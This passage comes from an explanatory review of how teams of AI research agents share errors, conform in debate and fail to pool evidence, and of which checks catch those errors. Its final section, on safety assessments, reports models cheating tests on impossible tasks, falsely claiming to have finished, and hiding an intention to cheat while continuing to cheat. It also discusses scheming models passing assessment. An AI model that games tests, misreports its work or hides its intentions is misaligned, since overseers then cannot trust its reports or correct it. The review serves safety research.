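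The Hanabi results partly fit this description. Observers misread players who had received a hint 32% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 11% of the time with Opus 5.5. All three observers were wrong 16% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and still 9% of the time with Opus. If their errors had been independent, these rates would have been 3.4% and 0.15%. When one copy of Opus misread such a player, the other three copies did too in 78% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini.

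Extra reasoning did not solve the problem. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens per answer and was no more accurate on players who had received a hint. In Kohli's main test, asking the judges to reason step by step raised their average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. These are only two tasks, and extra reasoning clearly helps with many others, but when models start from the same misreading, it can easily leave that misreading uncorrected.

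Better models make fewer mistakes, and probably fewer shared mistakes, but shared mistakes decline more slowly than others. Disagreements within a team of better models are therefore a worse guide to how many errors remain. The evidence for the newest models is still limited because it comes mainly from one card game and one developer's models.

### From quizzes to research judgements

These studies mostly used questions with a fixed wording and a known answer. Research agents decide what to test, whether an experiment was fair and what its result means, and the correlation of their errors in such decisions can't be calculated as directly. A correlation of 0.44 on quiz questions is therefore not an estimate for a team of agents doing alignment research. Goel and colleagues say that measuring similarity in free text remains an open problem, and Kohli warns that correlations may differ for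 open-ended work or code review.

Shared errors should be less common in research when agents can check their answers. The models in these studies had no search tools and could not run experiments, so they had to rely on what they learned in training. An agent that looks up the actual attendance at a conference will not repeat a common guess. Experiments and automatic scoring can also correct shared mistakes.

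Agents in a research project often choose their own questions, which could make the problem worse because a blind spot can affect which experiments they run as well as how they read the results. The teams described earlier already show some convergence. In the April alignment study, agents without assigned directions soon settled on similar ideas, and in the 936-agent study, many agents misread null results as proof of no effect. Similar ideas are not necessarily wrong, but a critic with the same training might miss a mistake like the one about null results.

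In the earlier example, 20% of the proposer's plans contain a serious flaw and the critic misses 30% of flaws, so 6% of all plans go forward with an undetected flaw. With three independent critics, any of whom can stop a plan, this falls to $0.2 \times 0.3^3$, or about 0.5%. But if none of the critics can detect half of the flaws, and each misses 30% of the rest, one critic lets through 13% and three let through 10.3%. The second and third critics catch most of the detectable flaws that the first one misses, but none of the flaws that all three are unable to detect.

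Goel and colleagues trained strong models on the labels of weaker ones, as in the April study, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The strong model improved more on tasks where its mistakes differed from its teacher's. This relationship weakened considerably but remained after they controlled for the difference in accuracy. The two models can apparently learn from each other only where their errors differ, and the same may be true of a researcher and a critic.

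## How does discussion between agents lead to a wrong consensus?

When every agent on a team gives the same wrong answer, they may all have made the mistake separately, or some may have started with the right answer and dropped it after reading the others' answers. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's MMLU-Pro experiment, five independent answers from Llama 3.1 8B were unanimous and wrong on 2.4% of questions. After five copies of the model debated for three rounds, this rose to 16.4%. The debate mainly made the agents agree and barely affected accuracy. A vote on the first-round answers would have scored within a percentage point of the final result.

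### When does another round help?

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes this process with a simple model. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability $a$, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability $b$. If a share $p$ of the agents are right before the round, the expected share afterwards is

$$p' = p(1-b) + (1-p)a.$$

Accuracy falls if the team loses more right answers than it gains, which happens whenever

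$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, the threshold is 75%. A team that starts at 85% loses 8.5 points and gains 4.5, so it falls to 81%. A team that starts at 60% loses 6 points and gains 12, so it rises to 66%. Further rounds bring both teams closer to 75%. Here a wrong agent is three times as likely to be corrected as a right one is to be misled, but the better team still gets worse because it has few wrong agents to correct. A research team that already interprets most of its results correctly could lose accuracy in the same way by discussing them all again.

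The model assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same however many peers agree, which is unlikely for real agents. If the chance of switching is instead proportional to the share of peers on the other side, the threshold disappears. Accuracy then rises if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones, falls if they are less persuasive, and stays level if the two are equally persuasive. If large majorities have a disproportionate influence, the threshold has the opposite effect, so teams above it move towards the right answer and teams below it move towards the wrong one. When right and wrong answers are equally persuasive, this threshold is 50%, so discussion strengthens whatever most agents already believed.

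### Debate as a random walk

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue that debate by itself does not raise expected accuracy. They represent an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent chooses an answer at random, with probability proportional to its weight. It then reads the team's answers and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

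Suppose there are two possible answers, and each of five agents starts with a weight of 6 on the right one and 4 on the wrong one. Each agent gives the right answer with probability 60%, so on average three of the five answers are right. Each agent then reads all five answers and adds 1 to the matching weight for each, which brings its expected weights to 9 and 6. Its expected belief in the right answer is still 9/15, or 60%. The belief rises to 11/15 (73%) if all five answers are right and falls to 6/15 (40%) if all five are wrong. A process like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, is called a martingale.

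The proof assumes that agents count answers without judging the arguments for them, and that an agent's peers are on average as likely to be right as it is. An agent that can recognise a valid argument would break the first assumption. The theorem explains why counting answers doesn't help, but only experiments can show whether agents do more than count.

Discussion can make a team's majority vote less accurate even if the average agent stays as accurate as before. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi analyses agents that sometimes copy a randomly chosen peer. Five independent agents that are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 84% of the time. If they copy one another until they all agree, the shared answer is right 70% of the time, and the chance that all five are wrong rises from 0.2% to 30%.

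Choi and colleagues tested debate with two small models on seven benchmarks each. On average, a single run was right 67.0% of the time, a vote over five independent answers was right 74.7% of the time, and a two-round debate among the same five agents was right 71.5% of the time. The average agent's accuracy barely changed from round to round, as the theory predicts.

Voting's 3-point lead over debate was inconsistent, since debate won in six pairs, tied in one and lost in seven. About half of the gap comes from one small Qwen model on arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. The results show that debate had no reliable benefit, but not that it usually lowers scores by 3 points. Giving the agents different professional roles made little difference, although debate did slightly better than voting on medical questions (84% against 82%).

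In another test, Choi and colleagues prevented agents from changing an answer once it was right. After five rounds, Qwen's average rose from 71% to 83%. Some of this gain comes from repeated guessing, and the method can't be used without an answer key. They also tried a more practical rule, telling agents to keep any answer that matched the majority. This raised the two-round average from 73% to 76%, still just below the 77% for a simple vote.

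### Giving in to the majority

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often go along with a group that gives the same wrong answer, but less often when someone else dissents. Researchers have since run similar experiments on language models. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, asked four small open models multiple-choice questions, showed them the answers of six invented peers, and asked again. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers in the baseline and 62.9% when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers in the baseline and 51.5% when all six peers were right.

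Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the baseline already favoured the right answer, which makes a switch to six wrong peers a bigger change than a switch to six right ones. The questions a model first gets wrong are also likely to be harder. Still, 62.9% is a high rate when the peers gave no reasons. It ranged from 18.4% for Gemma 2 9B to 95.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. Labelling one of the mixed peers with a title such as "team leader" or "research director" raised the rate from 15.6% to 20.6%, so a lead agent's opinion may carry extra weight just because of its title.

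Some agents change their answers without peer pressure. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, studied questions on which five GPT-4o agents disagreed. The agents changed 37% of their answers when asked to reconsider without seeing any others. Of the answers they kept, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer once the agent saw what its peers had chosen. These 960 switches consisted of 349 corrections, 295 new errors and 316 moves from one wrong answer to another. A full exchange of reasoning gave the same majority-vote accuracy as private reconsideration (77.35%) but used 57% more tokens.

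A single dissenter can greatly reduce conformity. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama 3 70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six agents to three, with a large drop as soon as one of the six disagreed. Adding agents to a unanimous group seems to matter less. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that ten peers were often no more persuasive than five. Every model it tested conformed, but mainly when the group's answer was close to the model's own.

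That finding suggests that a few agents could move a model far from its original view in small, plausible steps. In the arithmetic example, one agent might write that easy-first training made "no significant difference". A second shortens this to "no difference", and a third concludes that the order of the problems doesn't matter. Each change looks minor, but the last claim goes well beyond what a small experiment can support.

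Peers that explain their reasoning are more persuasive, but they are not always right. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that showing a reasoning model's thinking to another agent raised persuasion rates by an average of 21 percentage points. Thinking also made models up to 10 points less likely to accept wrong arguments on factual questions. In the GPT-4o experiment, agents changed 487 answers to a peer's only after reading their peers' reasoning. Of these changes, 30% corrected an error and 34% introduced a new one. Peers that seem capable or expert can have a similar effect, and *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites studies in which such peers overrode an agent's correct reasoning.

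Agents in teams of identical small models also conform often. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a model debate for three rounds. In the worst cases, agents adopted the most common answer 85.5% of the time, and their peers' explanations destabilised 70.0% of previously correct reasoning. On up to 32.3% of problems, the team voted against a right answer that at least one agent had found. Conformity was already high when each agent read the responses of only two others. The models all had 7 to 8 billion parameters and were much weaker than those used in current research systems.

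Agents may also conform more to peers in their own group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that agents followed a wrong consensus more often when it came from their own group than when it came from another. Telling agents to aim for correct answers doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), promising agents a payoff for each correct answer did not significantly reduce the number of right answers they abandoned, and in many cases they abandoned more.

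An agent that gives in to the majority may still hold its original view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined models' internal activity and found that agents that yielded to a unanimous majority still represented the premise behind their first answer. So if four agents accept a surprising result and a fifth agrees after reading their comments, its agreement adds much less support than if it had reached the same conclusion independently.

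### When each agent has part of the evidence

The agents in these experiments mostly had the same information. Members of a research team often don't, because each has read different papers and run different experiments. Psychologists study this situation with "hidden-profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong choice and the facts only individual members know reveal the right one.

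Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents must choose where to evacuate: a hill, a town reached through a tunnel or a city reached over a bridge. They all know that the town and the city have shelter ready and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails up the hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, the second that a dam is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the right choice is the hill, which has a driveway as well as the blocked trails.

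Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups of agents were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups. On three of the tasks, human groups also did worse, reaching 38.5% after discussion compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites an analysis of many human studies, which found that groups spend much more time discussing facts everyone knows than facts only one member knows.

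The agents' main problem was failing to share what they knew. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right only 3.7% of the time. When Li and colleagues forced every agent to disclose all its facts in the first round, accuracy rose to 92.6%. It reached 80.0% under a milder procedure, which required each agent to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarise the best evidence before voting. On another set of tasks, adding an agent instructed to dissent had less predictable effects. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%, so a critic can evidently disrupt a team that was already sharing information well.

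Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built a hidden-profile task that tests whether message content matters. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B choose the best of four candidates, each scored on ten criteria. All the agents see the same four criteria, which favour a decoy. The other six favour the best candidate, but each agent sees only two of those six. The decoy leads by 6 points on the criteria each agent sees, but the best candidate wins by 38 points to 32 across all ten. In the placebo condition, the agents read messages from discussions of other items.

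| Condition | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Choosing at random | 25.0% |
| Debate with placebo messages | 24.8% |
| Debate with real messages | 18.2% |
| Vote without discussion | 7.7% |

Debate was more accurate than voting, but placebo messages did at least as well as real debate and random choice did better, so the gain over voting doesn't show that the agents shared evidence. Before any discussion, about 79% of the agents' answers named the decoy, so anything that disrupts this choice can raise accuracy. When an agent and all four of its peers named the decoy, the agent abandoned it 63.0% of the time after reading placebo messages, but only 4.4% of the time after reading real ones. The real discussion mostly reassured the agents that their shared mistake was correct. The share of items on which every agent mentioned all its private criteria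 was only 6%.

The difference between real and placebo messages is within the margin of error, so this experiment doesn't show that relevant discussion is worse than irrelevant discussion. The experiment also tested only one small model, from 2024. Its clearest result is the gap between 18.2% and 92.5%, because the team had all the evidence it needed but mostly failed to combine it.

A team of research agents could easily accept a wrong result when only one of them has seen the evidence against it. For example, one agent might notice in a log file that some test problems leaked into the training data, while the other four see only an impressive score and a sensible explanation for it. If the discussion centres on the score, all five may accept the result. Separate contexts give each agent a fresh view, but they also mean that an important fact may be known to only one agent, and the others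 may not ask about it.

### When discussion corrects mistakes

Discussion works much better when some of the agents already have the right answer. Hao and colleagues showed a GPT-4o agent four peers' answers and varied how many were correct. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. One correct peer against three wrong ones helped only a little, so a lone agent that finds a real flaw in a result the others accept may well fail to convince them.

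Their main experiment also gives some reason for optimism. When at least one peer was right, agents with wrong answers switched to a right one 33.1% of the time, while agents with right answers switched to a wrong one 24.4% of the time. These figures adjust for how many peers supported the agent's first answer. Qu and colleagues did not adjust for this, which may be one reason they found the opposite. The higher rate of switching to right answers did not improve the GPT-4o team's vote, though, because on many questions no peer had the right answer.

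Arguments that agents can check are more promising. If a critic says that the scoring program can read the answer key, the other agents can open the file and look. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's model, a check filters the changes that agents make. If the check accepts 90% of changes to a right answer and 20% of changes to a wrong one, the earlier team's $a$ falls from 0.3 to 0.27 and its $b$ from 0.1 to 0.02, which raises the threshold from 75% to 93%. The team that started at 85% now improves to about 87% instead of falling to 81%.

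The instructions for a debate can encourage arguments of this kind. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), each debater is instructed to name two to four concrete checks that would settle the question and to adopt the opponent's valid points. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reports that this collaborative style improved error detection with the same number of tokens. His test of debate with split evidence and a way to check answers was less conclusive. Three agents each knew one of the requirements for a program, and unit tests checked their final attempts. Debate produced a working program 8.7 percentage points more often than placebo messages did, but the confidence interval (−1.3 to +18.8) includes zero.

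A team of agents can check a deception detector's score on a small model by rerunning the code, but this won't tell them whether the detector would work on a far more capable model. To judge that, they would have to rely on each other's arguments, and in most of these experiments agents who did so misled each other about as often as they corrected each other.

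## Which checks catch an error that every agent shares?

A check can catch an error that all the agents share only if its result depends on something other than their judgments. Votes and reviews consist of models' judgments, so they offer the least protection. A proof checker applies fixed rules, and a laboratory instrument gives the same reading whatever the agents predict, although someone still has to choose what to prove or measure. Checks that are more independent of the agents tend to require more resources.

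### Mixing model families

The easiest change is to run the agents on models from different developers, but those models can still share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from 12 providers. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. The average model was right about 75% of the time, so 15 independent voters with that accuracy would have reached about 98%. But the models tended to make the same mistakes, choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average when several got a question wrong.

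At least one model chose the right answer on 300 of the 305 questions (98.4%). Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answer but that no unsupervised way of combining the votes recovers it. However, each question had only four options, so fifteen models guessing at random would include the right answer on $1 - 0.75^{15}$, or 98.7%, of questions. The models were clearly not guessing at random, but when only one of the 15 chose the right answer, it may still have been luck.

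A vote may not select the right answer even when one model knows it. Suppose twelve models choose B and three choose C. A rule based only on the count gives the same answer whether B or C is right. Choosing the minority answer in such cases would lose more correct answers than it gained, because a 12–3 majority is usually right.

Close votes have the same problem. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, which read the same search results and decided whether 1,189 events had happened. The models split two to one on 211 questions, and the majority was right on 57.8% of these. Always siding with the lone model would have corrected 89 answers but made 122 correct answers wrong.

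Knowing which model to trust on each question would help, but this is hard to predict. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* tested four programs that chose a model after reading the question. The best of them gained about 9% of the possible improvement, with a margin of error that includes zero. GPT-5-mini, which received a summary of every model's strengths, chose the best overall model every time.

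The same paper gives an upper limit for any method that has to pick one of the models' answers. If all the models are wrong on a share $\beta$ of the questions, the method's accuracy can't exceed $1 - \beta$. The most it can gain over the best single model is therefore

$$(\text{error rate of the best model}) - \beta.$$

The table gives these figures for three kinds of question.

| Test | Models | Best model right | At least one model right | All models wrong |
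|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open-ended | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple-choice | 52 | 84.6% | 100% | 0% |

The science result depends heavily on the answer options. When the models answered 79 of these questions without options, all of them were wrong on the same ten (12.7%). Research questions seldom come with options, so this rate is probably the better guide to research work. However, the counts are small, and a panel of language models marked the open-ended science answers.

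Mixing models works best when they are about equally accurate. Across all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models, the majority vote scored an average of 10 points below the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When the models were similar in accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points. Mixing such models adds little cost, but it leaves most shared errors in place.

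In Kota's study, each of the three models was wrong about 18% of the time. When one model was wrong, a second was also wrong 63–77% of the time, depending on the pair. The models' vote was correct on 82.9% of questions, compared with about 91% if their errors had been independent. The vote was wrong on 203 questions, and on 114 of these all three models gave the same wrong answer.

Some of those errors came from the evidence rather than the models. In one case, none of the ten sources listed the actor Glen Powell among the hosts of a season of *Saturday Night Live*, so all three models wrongly concluded that he had not hosted. A fourth model reading the same sources would probably have made the same mistake, but a second search might have found the answer. In another case, the sources implied that a budget bill would cut over $800 billion from Medicaid, but all three models answered "no"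 because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. A different search might have helped there too, although all three models also tended to treat missing confirmation as evidence against the claim.

Confidence can help decide which unanimous answers need a closer look. When the three models agreed, they were right 97.9% of the time if their average confidence was above the median and 75.4% of the time if it was lower. Kota set this threshold using the same questions, so it might work less well on new ones.

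Gorbett and colleagues detected some shared errors without an answer key. They asked models separately about two statements of which exactly one must be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models both accept both statements, they share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this test detected 30–78% of the shared errors in the models' answers.

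The test requires only one extra question per claim. It misses every case where the models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are then wrong but consistent. Better models probably contradict themselves less, so the test is likely to miss more of their shared errors.

### A separate reviewer

A reviewer agent can have different instructions and a fresh context as well as a different model. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 036* that Yue Shen's team tried this in a protein design competition in autumn 2026, with agents acting as coordinator, executor and reviewer. The separate reviewer helped but did not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions.

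A reviewer can readily notice that the executor skipped a step, used the wrong file or claimed more than the results support, but it is much less likely to question an assumption that every agent shares. In protein design, for example, all three agents might trust a program that predicts whether a protein will attach to its target. If the program overrates a certain shape, the executor will choose that shape and the reviewer will see a good score. A coordinator that validates its workers' results, as in the centralised teams described earlier, has the same weakness.

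Laboratory tests show how many failures a review on paper would have to catch. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes an earlier project in which Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 targets, and outside laboratories tested them. According to the results quoted in Wilke (2026), *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, cells produced 95% of the designs, but only 354 of the 1,320 bound to their targets. This is a good success rate for protein design, but nearly three-quarters of the designs still failed at their main task.

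Testing a protein costs far more than reviewing it. Adaptyv, the laboratory company that ran the competition with Anthropic, advertised more than $1 million of testing for over 5,000 designs, or roughly $200 each. The agents' journal described earlier paid less than four cents per review. It therefore makes sense to use a reviewer to remove obvious failures before testing.

The competition's organisers used an AI prompt to select which submissions went to the laboratory. If the selecting model shares a blind spot with the designing models, the laboratory will still expose bad designs that pass selection, but it will never test good designs that the selector wrongly rejects. Testing a small random sample of the rejected designs would show how often this happens.

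Reviewers can do better if they have more than the text to go on, as the referees who ran code in the 936-agent study did. The verdict then depends mostly on the code's output and less on the reviewer's opinion.

### Formal proof

In mathematics, a program can replace the reviewer's opinion. Proofs written in the language Lean are detailed enough for software to check every step. The software accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results.

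Teams of agents have used Lean for some very long proofs. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom Math reports that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, took 24 days to do the same for the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages, and the agents' work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

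Suppose every agent on a team writing proofs in Lean believes that an intermediate result holds for all groups, when it fails for one. Lean will reject the proof at the step that depends on that result. Once Lean accepts a corrected proof, it doesn't matter how many agents believed it or whether they all ran on the same model. The agents can still waste time if they all overlook the same route to a proof. The check depends on Lean working correctly and on the agents not adding an unproved assumption, but Lean can list every assumption that a proof uses.

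The proof checker doesn't test whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. If an agent mistakenly required $n$ to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, the checker would accept a very short proof, because no number meets both conditions and there is nothing left to prove. A mathematician can easily spot such a mistake in a one-line statement. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because it relies on definitions of 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones.

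This kind of gap has already appeared. An OpenAI preprint from November 2026 determines how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two square matrices grows with their size. Its theorem allows calculations to use division, but Torres points out that the Lean version does not. Standard methods can remove divisions from such calculations, so the gap may be easy to close. Still, Lean has checked a narrower statement than the paper's. If every agent overlooks the difference, they will all take the accepted proof as verifying the paper's theorem.

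A formal proof may also leave people unable to explain why a theorem is true. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, exists only in Lean. In November, three mathematicians proposed a public project to check the proof, simplify it and make it readable. The organisers also want to study its new mathematics, which people can't learn from the checker's result alone.

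### Physical experiment

A proof can show what follows from a model of an instrument, but not whether the instrument behaves like the model. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura et al., 2026) describes a laboratory where agents had to deal with both questions. The agents worked on tiny defects in diamond whose spin, a magnetic property, responds to microwave pulses. A laser makes the defects glow, and their brightness reveals the state of their spins.

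A principal investigator (PI) agent running on GPT-6 chose the question, developed the theory and judged the results. Claude Fable 5 ran the instrument, and other agents proposed ideas, checked calculations and coordinated the work. The PI rejected 75 proposals over about 30 hours. The agents that wrote them could not see one another's ideas, yet 52 of the first 56 fresh proposals fell into a few recurring families. After the manager agent banned those families, the next nine proposals covered seven new directions.

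The question they settled on was how many measurements it takes to predict the diamond's response to any sequence of up to $L$ pulses. Each defect responds slightly differently, and nobody knows the exact mixture. The PI proved that $L^2 + 1$ suitably chosen calibration measurements are enough, provided that each defect's response to a pulse stays the same throughout a sequence, and that fewer can't guarantee a correct prediction. For up to three pulses, this means ten measurements. The predicted brightness for a new sequence $w$ is a weighted sum of the ten calibration results $C_j$:

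$$\hat{\mu}(w) = \sum_{j=1}^{10} h_j(w)\, C_j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{10} h_j(w) = 1.$$

The theory determines the weights $h_j(w)$.

The PI rejected the first experimental design because success would not have favoured the new law over ordinary interpolation. The calibration measurements formed a complete grid, so interpolation could have predicted the remaining results just as well. In the new design, the law and two interpolation methods made different predictions for four target sequences.

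Before the run, the PI fixed the weights, ten accuracy criteria and the controls. The experimentalist agent had to calculate and lock the predictions before analysing the targets. One control added the same angle to the phase of every pulse, which should leave the brightness unchanged. If any control failed, the result would count as inconclusive, however accurate the predictions were.

The first run met all ten accuracy criteria but failed the phase controls. The signal had risen 7.6% over the morning and jumped a further 2.9% at 11:48, when someone in the laboratory switched on the lights. The instrument had been alternating between two programs, so measurements that should have matched came from different points in the drift. The PI classified the run as inconclusive.

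The agents then changed how they collected the data but kept the criteria. They switched phases within a single program and randomised the order of the sequences. One short trial still failed the controls and another passed. The final six-hour run passed everything. In thousandths of a weighted photon count, the law had predicted a difference of $39.7 \pm 1.3$ between the targets, while the interpolation methods had predicted zero. The measured difference was $40.0 \pm 0.4$.

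The control worked because it compared a measurement with a limit the agents had already set. The failed control would have contradicted the agents even if they had all assumed that the signal was stable. However, an agent had to think of including the control, and a problem that affected the targets but not the controls could have gone unnoticed. The PI saw only the experimentalist's reports, not the raw data, so it could have missed an error in the analysis code.

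The measurements support the law's predictions for four sequences on one diamond. They don't test the claim that at least ten measurements are needed, which rests on the proof. No other laboratory has repeated the experiment yet, and we can't tell from one successful case how often agents would accept an inconvenient control result.

A second physics project used an even simpler control. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), an agent detected a magnetic signal from hydrogen nuclei after 61 minutes. It then switched off the process that was supposed to strengthen the signal and, within 12 minutes, confirmed that the signal depended on that process. Physical checks can also be slow and inconclusive. The agent later spent most of five hours trying to explain why its measurements drifted and reached no firm answer.

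### A protocol for one claim

A research team could combine these checks in the arithmetic example. The claim there is that a small language model does better at arithmetic if it trains on easy problems first rather than in random order.

| Step | What it catches | Effect on shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the prediction and the decision rule before training | Reinterpretation of a disappointing result | Removes shared bias in reading the result, if software applies the rule |
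| 2. Include a test that a rival explanation would fail | A result that fits several explanations | Removes shared error about that rival, but not about rivals nobody considered |
| 3. Have an agent on another model review the plan and code | Slips and departures from the plan | Mostly reduces individual error |
| 4. Run controls whose outcome is known | Faults in the training or scoring software | Removes shared error about any fault that affects the controls |
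| 5. Train several pairs of models | Lucky or unlucky runs | Reduces random error only |
| 6. Have someone rewrite the code from the protocol and rerun it | Mistakes in the original code | Reduces individual error if a similar model writes the code; can remove shared error if a person does |
| 7. Test on fresh problems from outside the team | Leaked answers and quirks of the original problems | Removes shared error that comes from the original data |

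For step 1, suppose the team decides that an improvement of less than 3 percentage points is too small to matter. The claim passes if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 3 points and fails if the whole interval lies below 3. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. This rule prevents the team from treating a wide interval as proof of no effect, a mistake that many of the 936 agents made. The team saves the rule where no agent can edit it, much as Anthropic's August system froze each method paper before training.

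The rival explanation in step 2 is the critic's original objection, that the easy-first model was trained on the hard problems most recently. The prediction should therefore require improvement on both an easy and a hard test.

In step 4, the team trains ten extra models on problems in newly shuffled orders. These should score about the same as the other random-order models. The team trains another ten on twice as many problems, and these should score higher. If they don't, the test may be unable to detect a real improvement.

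Suppose the team trains ten pairs of models in step 5, and the easy-first model wins by an average of 6 points on each test, with a standard deviation of 4 points between pairs. The 95% confidence interval is

$$6 \pm 2.26 \times \frac{4}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 6 \pm 2.9,$$

or about 3.1 to 8.9 points, so the claim just passes.

Rerunning the same program in step 6 would repeat any mistake in it, so the second programmer should see the protocol but not the original code. For step 7, an ordinary calculator program can generate new problems and their answers without any model's judgement. The agents should not see these problems until they have finished, as with the hidden benchmarks in the August study.

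The main comparison, the controls and the rerun each need 20 training runs. At half an hour per run, as in the August study, all 60 would take 30 hours on one chip.

If the claim passes in the original run and the rerun but not on the fresh problems, the team can say only that easy-first training helped on the original problems. If a control fails, the result is inconclusive even when the main comparison looks good. The team then has to find the fault and repeat the experiment under the same decision rule.

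## Can a safety assessment rest on research by similar agents?

Before a company releases a powerful new model, somebody has to judge whether it is safe. No single experiment can settle this, so the judgement has to combine many findings. Bowkis and colleagues call it an overall safety assessment, and it estimates the probability that the model is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. In May 2026 they argued that automated research could make the estimate badly wrong even if no agent intends sabotage.

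### From honest research to a false assessment

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps assess the next. People and many copies of Agent 0 do the research on Agent 1. If the assessment is good enough, Agent 1 joins the workforce that assesses Agent 2, and people hand over more of the research each time. The hope is that each model is only slightly more capable than the last, so the existing one can manage the extra research. A single false assessment would release an unsafe model and let it help assess its successor. Small risks also accumulate. If ten successive models each had an independent 2% chance of scheming, the chance that at least one was scheming would be about 18%.

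Researchers have to judge a capable model from proxies, such as honesty tests, and people often misjudge how far the results carry over. Agents that learn from human approval will learn the same errors of judgment. For example, if reviewers tend to accept a clean result on a small model as evidence about a large one, training on their approval would teach agents to write papers that draw this inference. The people who later check the papers would accept it too.

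Models available when Bowkis and colleagues wrote already overstated what they had done. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Researchers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible. They have no such fact to check against when an agent overstates what an honesty test implies about a future model.

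Combining the papers creates another problem. The assessment could be wrong even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty, because an assumption that fails in one paper may fail in all of them.

Science usually recovers from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a substance called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Their mistake did little harm in the decades it took to correct, but a company that releases a scheming model may not get the chance to correct its own. This part of the argument is most convincing for a model that could do irreversible harm soon after release. With weaker models, developers can still learn from failures that appear in use.

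### Why reviewers may miss more errors

Human researchers also make mistakes that reviewers overlook, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in automated research may be harder to spot. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

Optimisation pressure is the best-supported concern. Training favours work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites an experiment by Baker and others that shows a similar effect. When they trained a model not to write down its intention to cheat, it hid the intention and went on cheating.

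Agents may also make mistakes unlike human ones. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming as `scheming_test.py`, revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check. Once someone notices the mistake, a simple program can search for it. Subtler leaks would be harder to find, because models can sometimes recognise a text's author from small clues.

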